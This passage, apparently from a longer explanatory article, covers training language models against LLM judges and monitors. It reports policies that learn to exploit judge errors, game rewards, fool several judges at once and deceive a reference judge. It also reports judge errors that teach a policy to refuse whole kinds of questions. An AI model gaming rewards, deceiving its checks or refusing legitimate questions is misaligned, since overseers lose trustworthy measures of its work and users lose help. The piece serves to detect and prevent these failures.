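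Using easier problems, which raises *s*, also helps. If the policy solves them 70% of the time, the right side is only 0.3, and even the weakened monitor is good enough. Wong and colleagues, like Lyu, Zhao and Qin before them, found less exploitation on easier problems, though such problems may also teach the policy less.

The best results came from combining a more capable judge as monitor, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems, which together sharply reduced exploitation on two of the three tasks. A lower threshold means more false alarms, so it suits tasks where it is acceptable for honest answers to lose some reward. Wong and colleagues still advise developers to fix the flaw in the reward where they can rather than rely on monitoring.

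#### When several judges are better than one

Using a jury of several judges reduces independent errors but not errors the judges share. If three judges each independently flag 10% of good answers by mistake, all three will flag the same good answer only 0.1% of the time. But if the same answers mislead all three, that rate is 10%, and adding more judges that make the same mistakes won't lower it.

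In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Russell (2026) reports how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers, reduced the effect of independent judge errors by flagging an output only if every repeated run of a judge failed it. Together with softer rubrics and a better choice of judge models, this cut confirmed false alarms by 99%. Requiring unanimity can also let real faults through, since three judges that each independently catch a fault 80% of the time all catch it only 51% of the time. The new system still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures, but it is more likely to miss subtler faults.

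MagicSchool used these judges to monitor a product whose outputs did not adapt to them, but a policy in training does adapt, and it can learn to exploit an error the judges share much more easily than a random one. Wong and colleagues found that artificial monitors with random errors did less harm than real ones of similar accuracy, and that exploits learned against one judge also misled others. The five-judge vote that Yue and Vance tried failed because its members doubted the same right answers.

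### A procedure for a training run

No single repair is reliable enough to use alone, but the results support a sequence of fairly cheap checks:

1. Before training, collect a large sample of the starting policy's answers and look for bad patterns that the judge accepts. Rank them by exposure, as Lyu and colleagues did, and give the judge exactly the text it will receive in training. Their judges received only the boxed final answer or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters, and a test on full answers could have found different errors.
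2. Check which good answers the judge rejects, sorted by subject, because a few rejections can make a policy refuse a whole kind of question, as Yue and Vance found.
3. If the judge needs further training, use answers from the current policy, since judges trained on other models' answers brought Whitehouse and colleagues' policy no benefit. Have people check a sample of the labels.
4. Test every correction to the score before relying on it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying it to at least two models, either in training or by selecting the best of several answers, and then comparing length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Selection is the cheaper option because it needs no training.
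5. During training, have a reference judge score each checkpoint, and have people read some of the answers with the highest rewards. The reading is essential, because a policy can learn to deceive the reference judge too, as it did for Liu, Yu and colleagues. With a rubric, the self-internalization gap gives a further warning without an outside judge.
6. Track refusals, answer length, copied text and missing scores separately from the reward. In Pham and colleagues' runs, the reward rose while each of the first three went wrong in at least one of them, and missing scores hid part of the problem in Nagori's.
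7. If the policy starts to exploit an error, return to an earlier checkpoint, fix the error and repeat the first step. Lyu and colleagues found that another exploit can soon replace a blocked one.
8. After training, compare the policy with the original model using a judge that doesn't have the rubric, and test it on tasks the training judge never scored. Raj and colleagues found that training against a judge cost their model 24 to 38 points on tests of extracting short answers from a text, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. The model had begun to wrap each answer in a full sentence. Usually the right answer was still in there, but when the task involved two languages, it was sometimes lost.
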